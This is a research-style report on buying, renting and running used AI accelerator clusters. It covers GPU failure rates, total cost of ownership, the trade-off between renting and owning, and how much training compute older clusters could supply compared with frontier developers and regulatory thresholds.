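The two generations have different weaknesses. Delta's H100s had uncorrectable memory errors about three times as often per GPU as its A100s, partly because they have 2.4 times as much memory. But the A100s had 1,922 errors in the links between GPUs and 3,857 in a small onboard control processor, while the H100s had no link errors and three processor errors. Delta's H100s are packaged with Nvidia's own CPU, so H100s in ordinary servers may do worse. Servers of both kinds were available more than 99% of the time, with an average of nine to ten minutes of downtime a day.

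V100s lack the built-in recovery features that kept Delta's H100s usable after 92% of uncorrectable memory errors. Oles, Schmedding and colleagues report in *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* that such errors were rare on Summit's V100s but always ended the job.

### How interruptions grow with the number of chips

A training run stops when any one of its servers fails, so the time between interruptions shrinks as the cluster grows. Kokolis and colleagues use this formula:

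time between interruptions = 1 ÷ (number of servers × failures per server per day)

At 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, one server runs for an average of about 154 days between failures. A cluster of 2,048 servers with 16,384 GPUs runs for an average of 1.8 hours between failures.

They also estimate how much of the time the cluster does useful work. If T is the time between interruptions, s the time to save a copy of the model, r the time to restart and i the interval between saves, then:

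useful share ≈ (1 − (r + i/2) ÷ T) ÷ (1 + s ÷ i)

The best interval is about √(2sT). The table assumes five minutes to save, ten minutes to restart and the same failure rate for every server. It replaces each B200 with seven A100s, roughly the ratio of their 16-bit peak speeds.

| Cluster | Servers | Time between interruptions | Useful share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s | 1 | 154 days | 99% |
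| 56 A100s | 7 | 22 days | 98% |
| 128 B200s | 16 | 10 days | 97% |
| 896 A100s | 112 | 33 hours | 93% |
| 1,024 B200s | 128 | 29 hours | 92% |
| 7,168 A100s | 896 | 4 hours | 78% |

At any size, the older cluster fails seven times as often as the B200 cluster it matches. This hardly matters for a firm with a few dozen GPUs, which loses only about 1% of its training time. A group trying to match 1,024 B200s would lose 14 percentage points and need even more A100s to compensate. NVIDIA's benchmarks suggest that it takes 12 A100s to match one B200 on language models. At that ratio, the cluster would fail every 2.4 hours and do useful work about 71% of the time.

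These estimates assume that the owner finds faults and restarts quickly. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that when Meta trained OPT-175B, an earlier language model, on 992 A100s, it had to restart more than 105 times, or about once every 14 hours. The formula predicts an interval of about 30 hours for a cluster of that size. *ReviveMoE* cites a review in which dealing with failures took up 56% of that run's training time. A less experienced team could do just as badly with used chips.

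New hardware can also be unreliable at first. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of up to 2,048 recently introduced accelerators. The cluster's longest run without a failure rose from 24 hours in March to 80 in July, as engineers automated the detection and repair of faults. Owners of older chips benefit from years of such fixes, which may offset some of the disadvantage of having more servers.

### Whether age makes chips fail

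Titan is the clearest case of GPUs failing more often as they aged. For its first two years, failures interrupted jobs about once a week. The rate began rising in mid-2015, about two and a half years after the machine entered service, and at its worst Titan lost an average of 12 servers a day. But Zimmer and colleagues traced the problem to a manufacturing fault on the cards, outside the GPU chip. Heat made it worse, and GPUs at the top of a rack failed sooner than those lower down. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), which analyzed more than 100,000 GPU-years of data, also found that reliability depended on how well the machine removed heat.

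Later works derive very different failure rates from the Titan data. Cao and colleagues use a survival rate of about 90% over five years, so they chose 10% spares. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an average life of 2.8 years, or roughly 0.3 failures per GPU each year. At that rate, a cluster of 128 GPUs with 10% spares would use up all 13 in about four months. Much of the difference probably depends on whether one counts the defective early cards, since the replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer. A buyer whose lot shares a hidden defect could face the higher rate.

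Delta shows no sign of aging so far. Its error rate fell to about a tenth of its testing level once regular operation began, and Cui and colleagues then found no clear trend over two and a half years. That period is too short to show what happens to a chip in its sixth or eighth year. The used V100s were older and lost only one GPU in 128 over a year, but the team had already removed the weak ones.

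None of these studies separates the effects of age from those of heat, workload and manufacturing defects. They give a buyer more reason to ask how hot the chips ran, and whether others from the same batch have failed, than to reject a chip for its age alone.

### Mixing chip generations

A buyer who collects chips from several sources may end up with more than one generation, which can slow training badly. If a developer divides the work equally, every chip has to wait for the slowest. Adding eight A100s to eight H100s then gives 16 chips working at the A100's pace, equal to about five H100s at peak speed, so the eight H100s would be faster alone. Dividing the work unevenly avoids this slowdown, but it takes the kind of engineering that Ant Group needed for its Ling models.

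Unreliable chips also spoil a mixture quickly. Zimmer and colleagues calculated how long a job on 4,000 of Titan's GPUs would run between failures:

| Replacement GPUs | Original GPUs | Hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 57 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 28 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 19 |
| 0 | 4,000 | 11 |

When original cards made up a quarter of the total, the time between failures fell by half. Oak Ridge could not replace them all, so in July 2017 it changed its scheduling software to give large jobs more of the newer GPUs. The owner of a small cluster can similarly train on one matched set of chips and use the rest to test programs or serve finished models.

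## Working out the full cost of used, new and rented chips

An old chip can cost more to run than to buy. A V100 bought for $60 and run at its full 300 watts uses about $315 worth of electricity a year at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). A buyer comparing used, new and rented chips therefore needs the total cost of ownership:

total cost = purchase + housing + electricity + repairs + staff − resale value

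A firm without a data center of its own usually rents space in someone else's, an arrangement called colocation. The landlord charges for the power the tenant reserves, and normally bills electricity separately:

housing = kilowatts reserved × rent per kilowatt per month × months

electricity = average kilowatts drawn × hours × price per kWh

The extra power that older chips need raises both bills.

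### The 9,600 A100s against new B200s

Core 4's eBay cluster is a good test case because its price and hardware are public. The table compares the cluster with enough new B200s to match its peak 16-bit speed.

| Input | Used A100s | New B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed per chip (teraFLOP/s) | 312 | 2,250 |
| Number of chips | 9,600 | 1,331 (9,600 × 312 ÷ 2,250) |
| Price per chip, including its share of the server | $6,219 | $75,000 |
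| Purchase price | $59.7 million | $99.8 million |
| Eight-GPU servers | 1,200 | 167 |
| Maximum power per server | 6.5 kW | 14.3 kW |
| Power to reserve | about 8 MW | about 2.4 MW |

The speeds and the power per server are Nvidia's ratings. The A100 servers add up to 7.8 MW, and the cluster's 900 management servers bring the total to roughly 8 MW. Supermicro fits its eight-A100 server with four 3,000-watt power supplies, some of them backups, which is consistent with a maximum draw of about 6.5 kW. For the B200s, SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.7 kW per chip gives 2.3 MW, close to the figure in the table.

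The prices are less certain. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives its $75,000 per B200 from a $600,000 quote for a complete eight-chip server. Philpot puts a server with eight of the newer B300s at about $500,000, or $62,500 per chip. The exchange Stoa shows $43,860 for a B200, apparently without a server. Stoa's illustrative price for a complete H100 server is about 18% more than for eight separate chips, and the same markup would bring a B200 to about $52,000. So $75,000 is at the high end, which makes the used cluster look cheaper by comparison.

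The asking price for the A100s could also be too high, because Core 4 Solutions invited lower offers and ServerNews valued the main parts at $28.1 million. But Core 4 asks $2.6 million for its liquid-cooled lot of 240 A100s, or about $10,800 per chip. Those chips have 80 GB of memory instead of 40 GB, and the price includes network and cooling equipment.

### Adding electricity and rent

Running at full load for three years (26,280 hours), the used cluster would consume about 210 million kWh and the new one about 63 million. At the American price of 12 cents per kWh that Cao and colleagues use, that electricity would cost $25.2 million for the used cluster and $7.6 million for the new one. Hardware and electricity together would cost $84.9 million for the used cluster and $107.4 million for the new one. On these two costs, the used cluster is cheaper unless electricity costs more than 27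 cents per kWh, as it does for some businesses in California.

Data center rent changes the result. The *North America Data Center Report* (2025) from the property firm JLL lists average monthly rents of $144 per kilowatt for tenants taking 5 to 20 MW and $157 for those taking 1 to 5 MW. At those rates, the used cluster costs $41.5 million to house for three years (8,000 kW × $144 × 36 months) and the new one costs $13.6 million (2,400 kW × $157 × 36 months).

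| Cost over three years ($ million) | Used A100s | New B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 59.7 | 99.8 |
| Electricity | 25.2 | 7.6 |
| Rent | 41.5 | 13.6 |
| Total | 126.4 | 121.0 |

The new cluster is now about $5 million cheaper, but a lower estimate of the A100s' power use would reverse that. DeepSeek's engineers reported that Nvidia's A100 server drew 4.2 kW, well below its 6.5 kW maximum. At that level, the used cluster's electricity bill would fall by nearly $9 million, making it slightly cheaper than the new one.

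But the owner might not get all of that saving. *State of the Market* (2026), by the property firm CBRE, describes the spread of "take or pay" clauses, under which tenants pay for at least 60% to 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Rents have also risen since JLL's report. CBRE found that asking rents for 3 to 10 MW rose 8.3% in the first half of 2026.

### The break-even price per kilowatt

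The used cluster costs $40.1 million less to buy and needs 5,600 kW more power. If both clusters pay the same rate, the break-even price is:

$40.1 million ÷ (5,600 kW × 36 months) = about $199 per kilowatt per month

The break-even total of about $200 per kilowatt a month covers both rent and electricity. A kilowatt used around the clock at 12 cents per kWh costs about $88 a month, which leaves $112 for rent. JLL's average rent is higher, at $129 even for tenants taking more than 20 MW. With electricity at 5.6 cents, the price Cao and colleagues use for China, the break-even rent rises to about $158, and the used cluster is cheaper at JLL's rates.

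The break-even rent depends heavily on the two purchase prices. With electricity at 12 cents, it changes as follows:

| | B200s at $75,000 | B200s at $62,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Used cluster at $59.7 million | $112 | $29 |
| Used cluster at $28.1 million | $268 | $186 |

A buyer who negotiated the price down to the value of the parts could pay for ordinary colocation and still save money on 16-bit work. At the asking price, a buyer who could have bought new servers for $500,000 would save money only if the space were almost free.

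These figures leave out repairs, staff and resale value, all of which probably favor the new cluster. At the failure rate of Meta's larger A100 cluster, the older cluster's 1,200 servers would have about eight failures a day, and the new cluster's 167 would have about one. The older cluster would need more technicians, and keeping 10% extra chips as spares would cost roughly $2 million at the going price for bare 40 GB modules.

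Resale value could matter more. By late 2029, the A100s would be eight or nine years old, by which age the 16 GB V100 had lost more than 99% of its launch price. If the A100s kept a tenth of their purchase price and the B200s a quarter, the used cluster's owner would recover $6 million and the new cluster's owner $25 million, and the break-even rent would fall from $112 to about $17. Nobody can know these resale values in advance, but a buyer who ignores them is assuming that new chips will be worthless in three years.

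### The comparison at 8 bits

A developer that can train entirely in 8 bits, a mode the A100 lacks, needs 666 B200s to match the whole used cluster at peak speed. In NVIDIA's GPT-3 benchmark, one B200 matches 12 A100s, and at that ratio the developer would need 800. The costs below again use $75,000 per B200, 12-cent electricity and JLL's rents.

| Cost over three years ($ million) | Used A100s | 800 B200s | 666 B200s |
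|---|---|---|---|
| Power to reserve | 8 MW | 1.4 MW | 1.2 MW |
| Purchase | 59.7 | 60.0 | 49.9 |
| Electricity | 25.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Rent | 41.5 | 8.1 | 6.8 |
| Total | 126.4 | 72.6 | 60.5 |

The 666 new chips are cheaper than the used cluster both to buy and to run, so they are the better purchase at any rent. Electricity and rent alone for the used cluster come to $66.7 million, more than the total for the new chips. On these assumptions, a developer that can train in 8 bits and pays market prices for power would spend less on the new chips even if the used cluster were free.

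At the benchmark ratio, which is the more useful comparison for anyone training language models, the A100s would have to cost less than about $5.9 million, or $610 each, to be competitive. The used cluster's asking price would be too high even at nine to one, the low end of that benchmark's range.

The 16-bit comparison still suits some buyers. The B200's faster 8-bit mode does not help a developer whose programs do not work reliably at 8 bits, or a firm whose work depends mainly on memory. The used cluster also has more GPU memory, about 384 TB compared with 240 TB in 1,331 B200s.

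### When power runs out before money

All these totals assume that the buyer can find 8 MW. CBRE found that only 1.4% of colocation capacity in the main North American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, and that tenants had leased 80% of what was under construction. CBRE's *Colocation Insights* (2026) reports that Northern Virginia, the largest market, had 10.8 MW available. The used cluster would need about three-quarters of that, while the 1,331 B200s would need less than a quarter. CBRE reports that tenants there struggle to find 5 to 10 MW in one place, and that asking rents for more than 10 MW reached $160 to $185 per kilowatt.

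When power is the limit, the buyer should compare how much computing each chip does per kilowatt, because a low purchase price can't make up for a lack of power. A site with 1 MW to spare could run about 1,200 A100s or 560 B200s, based on the maximum ratings above. Together, the B200s would be 3.4 times as fast at 16 bits and 6.7 times as fast at 8 bits. A firm that fills the site with A100s gives up that extra speed until it replaces them.

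Barkr says the same H100 server is worth more in a data center with secure power than in a warehouse, because the shortage has moved from chips to electricity. A buyer who needs to take delivery of a used cluster gets the servers without secure power and then has to find it.

Older buildings are a partial exception. CBRE puts the traditional power density of air-cooled racks at 3 to 10 kW. A 10 kW rack can power one A100 server, but not a B200 server at its 14.3 kW maximum. Converting an air-cooled data center to liquid cooling can add more than six months. A university with many half-empty racks and no budget for new cabling might therefore get more use from A100s, if the building as a whole has power and cooling to spare.

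Cheap or stranded power favors old chips more strongly. Power is stranded when its producer can't sell it elsewhere, for example because a wind farm generates more than the local grid can carry. If the buyer has free electricity and its own building, the used cluster at $59.7 million costs about the same as the 800 B200s that match it on language models, and at $28.1 million it would cost much less. The buyer would still save money if the power were available for only part of the day, because an idle chip wastes less money when it was cheap to buy. However, training would have to stop and restart each time the power went off.

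The serving costs that Cao and colleagues calculated show how much the electricity price can matter. They count only hardware and electricity over three years, for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model with long prompts:

| Electricity price | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 cents per kWh (Chinese wind power) | $0.16 | $0.06 | $0.08 | $0.17 |
| 12 cents per kWh (United States) | $0.26 | $0.07 | $0.09 | $0.18 |

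*Dollars per million tokens*

With cheap power, the V100s cost slightly less than the B200s, but at the American price they cost over 40% more. At 12 cents, electricity makes up about three-quarters of the cost of the V100s but only a few percent of the cost of the B200s. Used A100s are cheapest in both rows. The used chips' prices again exclude their servers, and the comparison omits rent, which would raise the V100s' cost the most.

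A refused buyer with money can ignore many of these cost calculations, but power would still be scarce. The buyer would need a landlord or a site of its own, and CBRE notes that data-center owners are becoming more selective about their tenants' finances.

### Buying or renting 64 H100s

Most small firms would choose between a few used servers and a rental contract. Eight H100 servers, with 64 chips in total, would cost about $2 million. Stoa gives an illustrative quote of $1.95 million for eight, although it describes them as new. At Philpot's prices, eight used servers would cost $1.2 million to $1.4 million, but chip prices rose after he collected those figures.

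The rental price depends on the date and the contract. SemiAnalysis put the one-year rate at $2.35 per GPU-hour in March 2026. Valdi, a compute provider, offers eight-GPU servers with fast network links on its page *NVIDIA® H100 80GB SXM5* for $2.60 per GPU-hour on a one-year contract, or $3.20 for six months. At $2.60, 64 chips cost about $121,500 a month (64 × 730 hours × $2.60).

The owner pays to house and power the servers. Nvidia rates its eight-H100 server at a maximum of 10.2 kW, so eight servers need about 82 kW. JLL gives an average monthly rate of $327 per kilowatt for tenants taking less than 250 kW, or about $26,700 a month for the eight servers. The rate is "all in", which normally means that it includes electricity. A small tenant pays more per kilowatt than a large one but has only one bill to predict.

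months to break even = purchase price ÷ (monthly rental bill − monthly running cost)

At full use, the break-even time is $2 million ÷ ($121,500 − $26,700), or about 21 months. If repairs and part of an engineer's time add $15,000 a month, which is a guess, it rises to 25 months. At Philpot's lower purchase prices, and without the extra $15,000, it is 13 to 15 months.

Idle time matters if the firm could instead rent by the hour, because its rental bill would fall when it used the chips less, while an owner's costs stay nearly the same. The table shows how many months a $2 million purchase takes to break even, excluding repair and staff costs.

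| Rent per GPU-hour | In use 100% of the time | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year rate, October 2025) | 38 | 61 | 154 |
| $2.35 (one-year rate, March 2026) | 24 | 36 | 71 |
| $2.60 (Valdi's one-year quote) | 21 | 31 | 59 |
| $3.11 (Silicon Data's index, late November 2026) | 17 | 24 | 44 |

At a rental price of $2.60 an hour, an owner that uses its chips less than 22% of the time never breaks even, because renting for those hours would cost less than housing and powering the chips. An owner that uses them half the time breaks even after nearly five years, by which time the H100s may be too old to be worth running.

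This table overstates the penalty for leaving owned chips idle if a firm can't rent by the hour. SemiAnalysis reports that most rentals run for at least six months, and that some large neoclouds no longer offer single servers. A customer on a one-year contract pays for idle hours just as an owner does, so the 100% column applies. Such a firm should estimate how many months it will need the chips rather than how busy it will keep them.

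Resale can make owning cheaper than renting much sooner. After 12 months, the owner in the main example has spent about $2.32 million and the renter $1.46 million. Owning is therefore cheaper if the servers sell for more than $860,000, or 43% of their purchase price. That would have been easy in the rising market of 2026, but it may be much harder if the fall in Blackwell rents that began in November spreads to the H100.

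The renter also needs less cash up front. Valdi asks for 25% of the one-year contract, about $364,000, while the owner needs the full $2 million or a loan. A loan at 10% would add about $16,700 a month in interest at the start and push the break-even point past two years.

### What small owners have reported

Few small owners publish complete accounts. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* estimates that one of the university's research clusters supplied 810,100 GPU-hours in the year to date and avoided $2.7 million in cloud bills. The avoided bills work out to $3.33 per GPU-hour.

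The university warns that the $2.7 million estimate is the figure "most likely to be challenged". The estimate multiplies the hours allocated to users by public hourly prices, but the cluster's records don't show which model of GPU each job used. If all the hours were on A100s, and the university could have rented them at the lowest price Philpot found, $1.29 an hour, the same work would have cost about $1 million. The $2.7 million is also not a saving, since it does not subtract what the university spent on hardware, power and staff.

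*Was my $48K GPU server worth it?* (2026), an individual owner's account, describes costs that are easy to leave out of a spreadsheet. Building and maintaining the custom machine took a lot of time, which the owner did not count. Renter's insurance would not cover the machine, so the owner had to buy business insurance.

When renting, the owner had to decide whether each experiment was worth its price, but once the server was paid for, leaving it idle felt wasteful. This could bring a firm closer to the full use assumed in the 21-month estimate, though the firm may not have paid to rent a server for some of the extra experiments. Next time, the owner would buy a standard data-center server and place it in a colocation center.

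## What a cluster of older chips could train

A buyer needs to know whether a cluster could train anything useful, as well as what it costs and how much power it needs. Three clusters cover most of the range: Core 4's eBay lot of 9,600 A100s, the 64 H100s that a small firm might buy for about $2 million, and the 128 V100s that Cao and colleagues assembled for about $32,000.

### Training budgets for 90 days

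Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds. Multiplying the number of chips by peak 16-bit speed, utilization and seconds gives:

9,600 A100s: 9,600 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 = 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP

64 H100s: 64 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 = 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP

128 V100s: 128 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 × 7.776 × 10^6 = 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP

| Utilization | 9,600 A100s | 64 H100s | 128 V100s |
|---|---|---|---|
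| 20% | 4.7 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| 30% | 7.0 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 40% | 9.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 5.0 × 10^22 |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 6.2 × 10^22 |

An inexperienced team should probably plan for less than 40% utilization. Ant Group's published prices imply only about 20% for its Ling-Plus model. Breakdowns reduce the total further. At the failure rate of Meta's larger research cluster, the A100 cluster's 1,200 servers would have a failure about every three hours, and the run would make progress only about 74% of the time. That would cut the total from 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP to about 6.9 × 10^24. The 64 H100s would lose very little because they fill only eight servers.

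The V100 figure is the least reliable of the three because nobody has trained a model on that cluster. In serving, 128 GPUs were only 7.6 times as fast as four. If training gained as little from extra chips, the cluster would manage about 9 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, a quarter of the V100 figure.

Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token. In 90 days, the A100 cluster could therefore train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 22 trillion tokens, and the 64 H100s could train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion.

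### How long known models would take

The next table shows how long each cluster would take to match the training compute of some well-known models, assuming the same utilization as in the three calculations above and no time lost to failures. The compute figures for GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3 come from their published sizes and token counts, and the others are estimates by Epoch AI.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | 9,600 A100s | 64 H100s | 128 V100s |
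|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3 days | 5 months | 2 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 32 days | 4 years | 22 years |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 7.9 × 10^24 | 76 days | 10 years | 52 years |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 203 days | 26 years | 139 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 13 years | 626 years | 3,300 years |

The table's GPT-4 row can be compared with the original run, which also used A100s. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At the same efficiency, 9,600 A100s would take 234 to 260 days. That is somewhat longer than the table's 203 days because OpenAI's utilization works out to about a third, which is lower than the table assumes.

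xAI's Grok 4 still had the largest known training run in September 2026, according to Epoch AI. Larger runs may exist, since most laboratories keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI estimates the compute of some closed models from their benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its tests. An Epoch AI researcher told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs.

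The A100 cluster would reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 97 days, or about 130 with the expected breakdowns. The 64 H100s would take more than 12 years. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the A100 cluster would need 966 days (over two and a half years) without breakdowns.

Epoch AI estimates that training for more than about nine months is inefficient, because a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. A nine-month run on the A100 cluster would provide at most 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 2.1 × 10^25 after allowing for breakdowns. So the realistic limit for the largest used cluster publicly offered in 2026 is roughly the compute that trained GPT-4.

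### The gap to frontier developers

The 9,600 A100s equal about 3,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Multiple of the A100 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 580 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 530 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 400 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 330 |
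| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 200 |

These estimates are uncertain (Google DeepMind's ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million), but no plausible error would change the comparison much. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecast that OpenAI's computing power would grow about fourfold again in 2026, to around 7 million H100-equivalents. The gap in spending is just as wide. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so Core 4's asking price of $59.7 million would cover little more than half a day of Anthropic's computing.

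The gap for a single training run is smaller, because frontier developers use most of their chips for other things. Training Grok 4 took about 54 times the compute that the A100 cluster could supply in 90 days. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments instead of final training runs. A small developer also needs experiments to choose its data and settings. If it keeps half the cluster for them, its largest 90-day run falls to about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still more than DeepSeek-V3 used.

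The cluster is also large for one built from A100s. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 41,208 A100s in the clusters it tracks, and the eBay lot equals nearly a quarter of that. The index misses most of the A100s that Nvidia sold, but few of the missing ones are probably in clusters this big.

### Larger runs and better algorithms

Two trends change what an old cluster is worth, and they work in opposite directions.

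The first is the growth of frontier training runs, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts at a factor of five per year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. If the largest run keeps growing at that rate, a cluster that can do 1/54 of it today can do 1/270 of it a year later. The owner of old chips also misses out on improvements in new AI chips, whose performance per dollar has risen 49% per year since 2023.

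The second is that developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute, such as choosing better data or activating only part of the model for each token. Ling-Plus, for example, nearly matched Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU with about a fifth of the compute.

Estimates of how fast AI methods improve differ widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement per year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives three- to sixtyfold. One reason is that few pairs of models differ only in their methods. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar compute, the yearly gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points on its capability scale.

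If the yearly gain is known, the time until a cluster can train a model of some fixed capability is:

years = ln(compute needed today ÷ compute available) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, and assumes that each cluster trains for 90 days.

| Yearly efficiency gain | 9,600 A100s | 64 H100s | 128 V100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.4 years | 9.0 years | 11.4 years |
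| 3× | 2.2 years | 5.7 years | 7.2 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 3.5 years | 4.4 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 18 months | 23 months |

At the slower rates, the V100s and perhaps the H100s would wear out or lose software support before reaching that point. The A100 cluster would reach it in only a few years, even at the slowest rate.

These estimates may be too optimistic for small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as compute grows, so a developer with a thousandth of a frontier budget would have gained less from them.

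Better algorithms also do little to close the gap to the frontier, since the largest developers use them too and often keep their own discoveries secret. A small developer will eventually be able to train a model as capable as today's frontier model, but by then the largest developers will have better ones. A startup competing with OpenAI would still be far behind, but a group that wants one particular dangerous capability only has to reach a fixed level, which doesn't rise as the frontier advances.

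### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Some 2026 frontier models needed less compute than outsiders assumed. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

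The total includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP needs about 11 times the compute that the A100 cluster could supply in 90 days, compared with 54 times for Grok 4. BackslashN concludes that plans to control AI by monitoring large clusters may already be in trouble.

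Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. He guesses that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer with the newest methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it. A buyer of used chips would not have those methods unless someone published or leaked them, so the gap is probably larger than a factor of 11.

McCandlish also said a 10^26 FLOP threshold on its own can miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. The A100 cluster could exceed that in a little over three months, but smaller used clusters would stay far below it.

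### A small model for less than $7,000

The cheapest well-documented training run of 2026 is Puro-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Luo, Cui and colleagues (*Puro-2B*, 2026) trained it from scratch at Tsinghua University on RTX 5090s, Nvidia's gaming cards from 2025. They used 24 cards for ten days and then 96 cards for another week. The best version trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and cost about $6,900. A $4,400 version had a higher average score across 15 tests than Qwen2-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2024.

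By the same accounting, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B cost more than $1.5 million to train. Luo and colleagues saved money by using cheap cards, 8-bit arithmetic and a newer training algorithm, by training on the better text last, and by averaging several copies of the model saved late in training. The $6,900 covers only the GPU time of the final run, at about 31 cents an hour, and not the smaller experiments the team used to choose its data. An investment firm provided the computing resources.

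The run took about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which 64 H100s could do in eight days. It relied on the 8-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so it does not show that training on older chips is equally cheap. An A100 would have to use 16 bits. At 40% utilization, the run would take about 37,000 A100-hours, compared with 22,500 hours on the gaming cards. At $1.29 an hour, the lowest A100 rent that Philpot found, it would cost around $48,000, which a university department could still afford.

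Puro-2B also gives a rough measure of algorithmic progress at small scale, though one pair of models is weak evidence. Alibaba trained Qwen2-1.5B on about 7 trillion tokens, which took about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Two years later, the $4,400 version of Puro-2B matched it with about a sixth of the compute. That means training efficiency improved a little more than twofold per year, which is near the bottom of the published range and consistent with small runs benefiting less from new methods.

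A 2-billion-parameter model is useful for research and narrow commercial tasks, but it is far less capable than the models that worry policymakers. Developers with a small budget can do much more if they start from a model that someone else has already pretrained.

### Further training of open-weight models

Developers can download DeepSeek-V3 instead of repeating its 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, which would take 64 H100s four years. The same chips could train a downloaded 70-billion-parameter model on another 470 billion tokens in 90 days. Few small developers have that much specialized text, so they would usually run out of good data before compute.

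Some of the best-known results took far less compute. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere turned Qwen2.5-32B into a reasoning model called s1 by training it on 1,000 worked examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Soon afterwards, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, used reinforcement learning to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model at mathematics. The resulting model, DeepScaleR, scored about 43% on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, up from about 29%. The training took about 3,800 A100-hours, or 20 days on one eight-GPU server, which is direct evidence that A100s are good enough for such work.

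In late 2025, the American startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 from a Chinese open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, using 512 H200s for about two months. Those chips have eight times the combined peak speed of the 64 H100s but only about a sixth of the A100 cluster's.

In all three cases, much of the final model's ability came from the starting model. s1 also learned from a stronger model's worked solutions. Further training is therefore a cheap way to bring out or sharpen what a model can nearly do already, but a less certain way to add knowledge missing from its original training.

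### Why reinforcement learning suits older chips

In pretraining, a model learns to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, it writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the first model to make the better answers more likely. Reinforcement learning teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). The gains can be large. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

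Generating the answers can take up most of the computing time, and older chips compare better with newer ones at this than at pretraining. A model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each one, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed. The B200 has 3.9 times the A100's memory bandwidth, but 7.2 or 14.4 times its arithmetic speed.

Cao and colleagues' measurements support this. One B200 matched about 4.5 A100s when Meta's Llama models wrote long answers, compared with about 12 in NVIDIA's GPT-3 training benchmark. In their test with sampled conversations, the ratio was again 10 to 12, so the gap narrows mainly for work that produces long answers, such as training a model to reason through hard problems.

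Writing answers is also a form of serving, so slow network cards matter little and a failed server loses only a few unfinished answers. Because serving takes far less memory than training, one server of eight 80 GB A100s can hold its own copy of a 70-billion-parameter model with plenty of memory left. At the speeds Cao and colleagues measured, Core 4's lot of 240 A100s could generate about 14 billion tokens a day with such a model.

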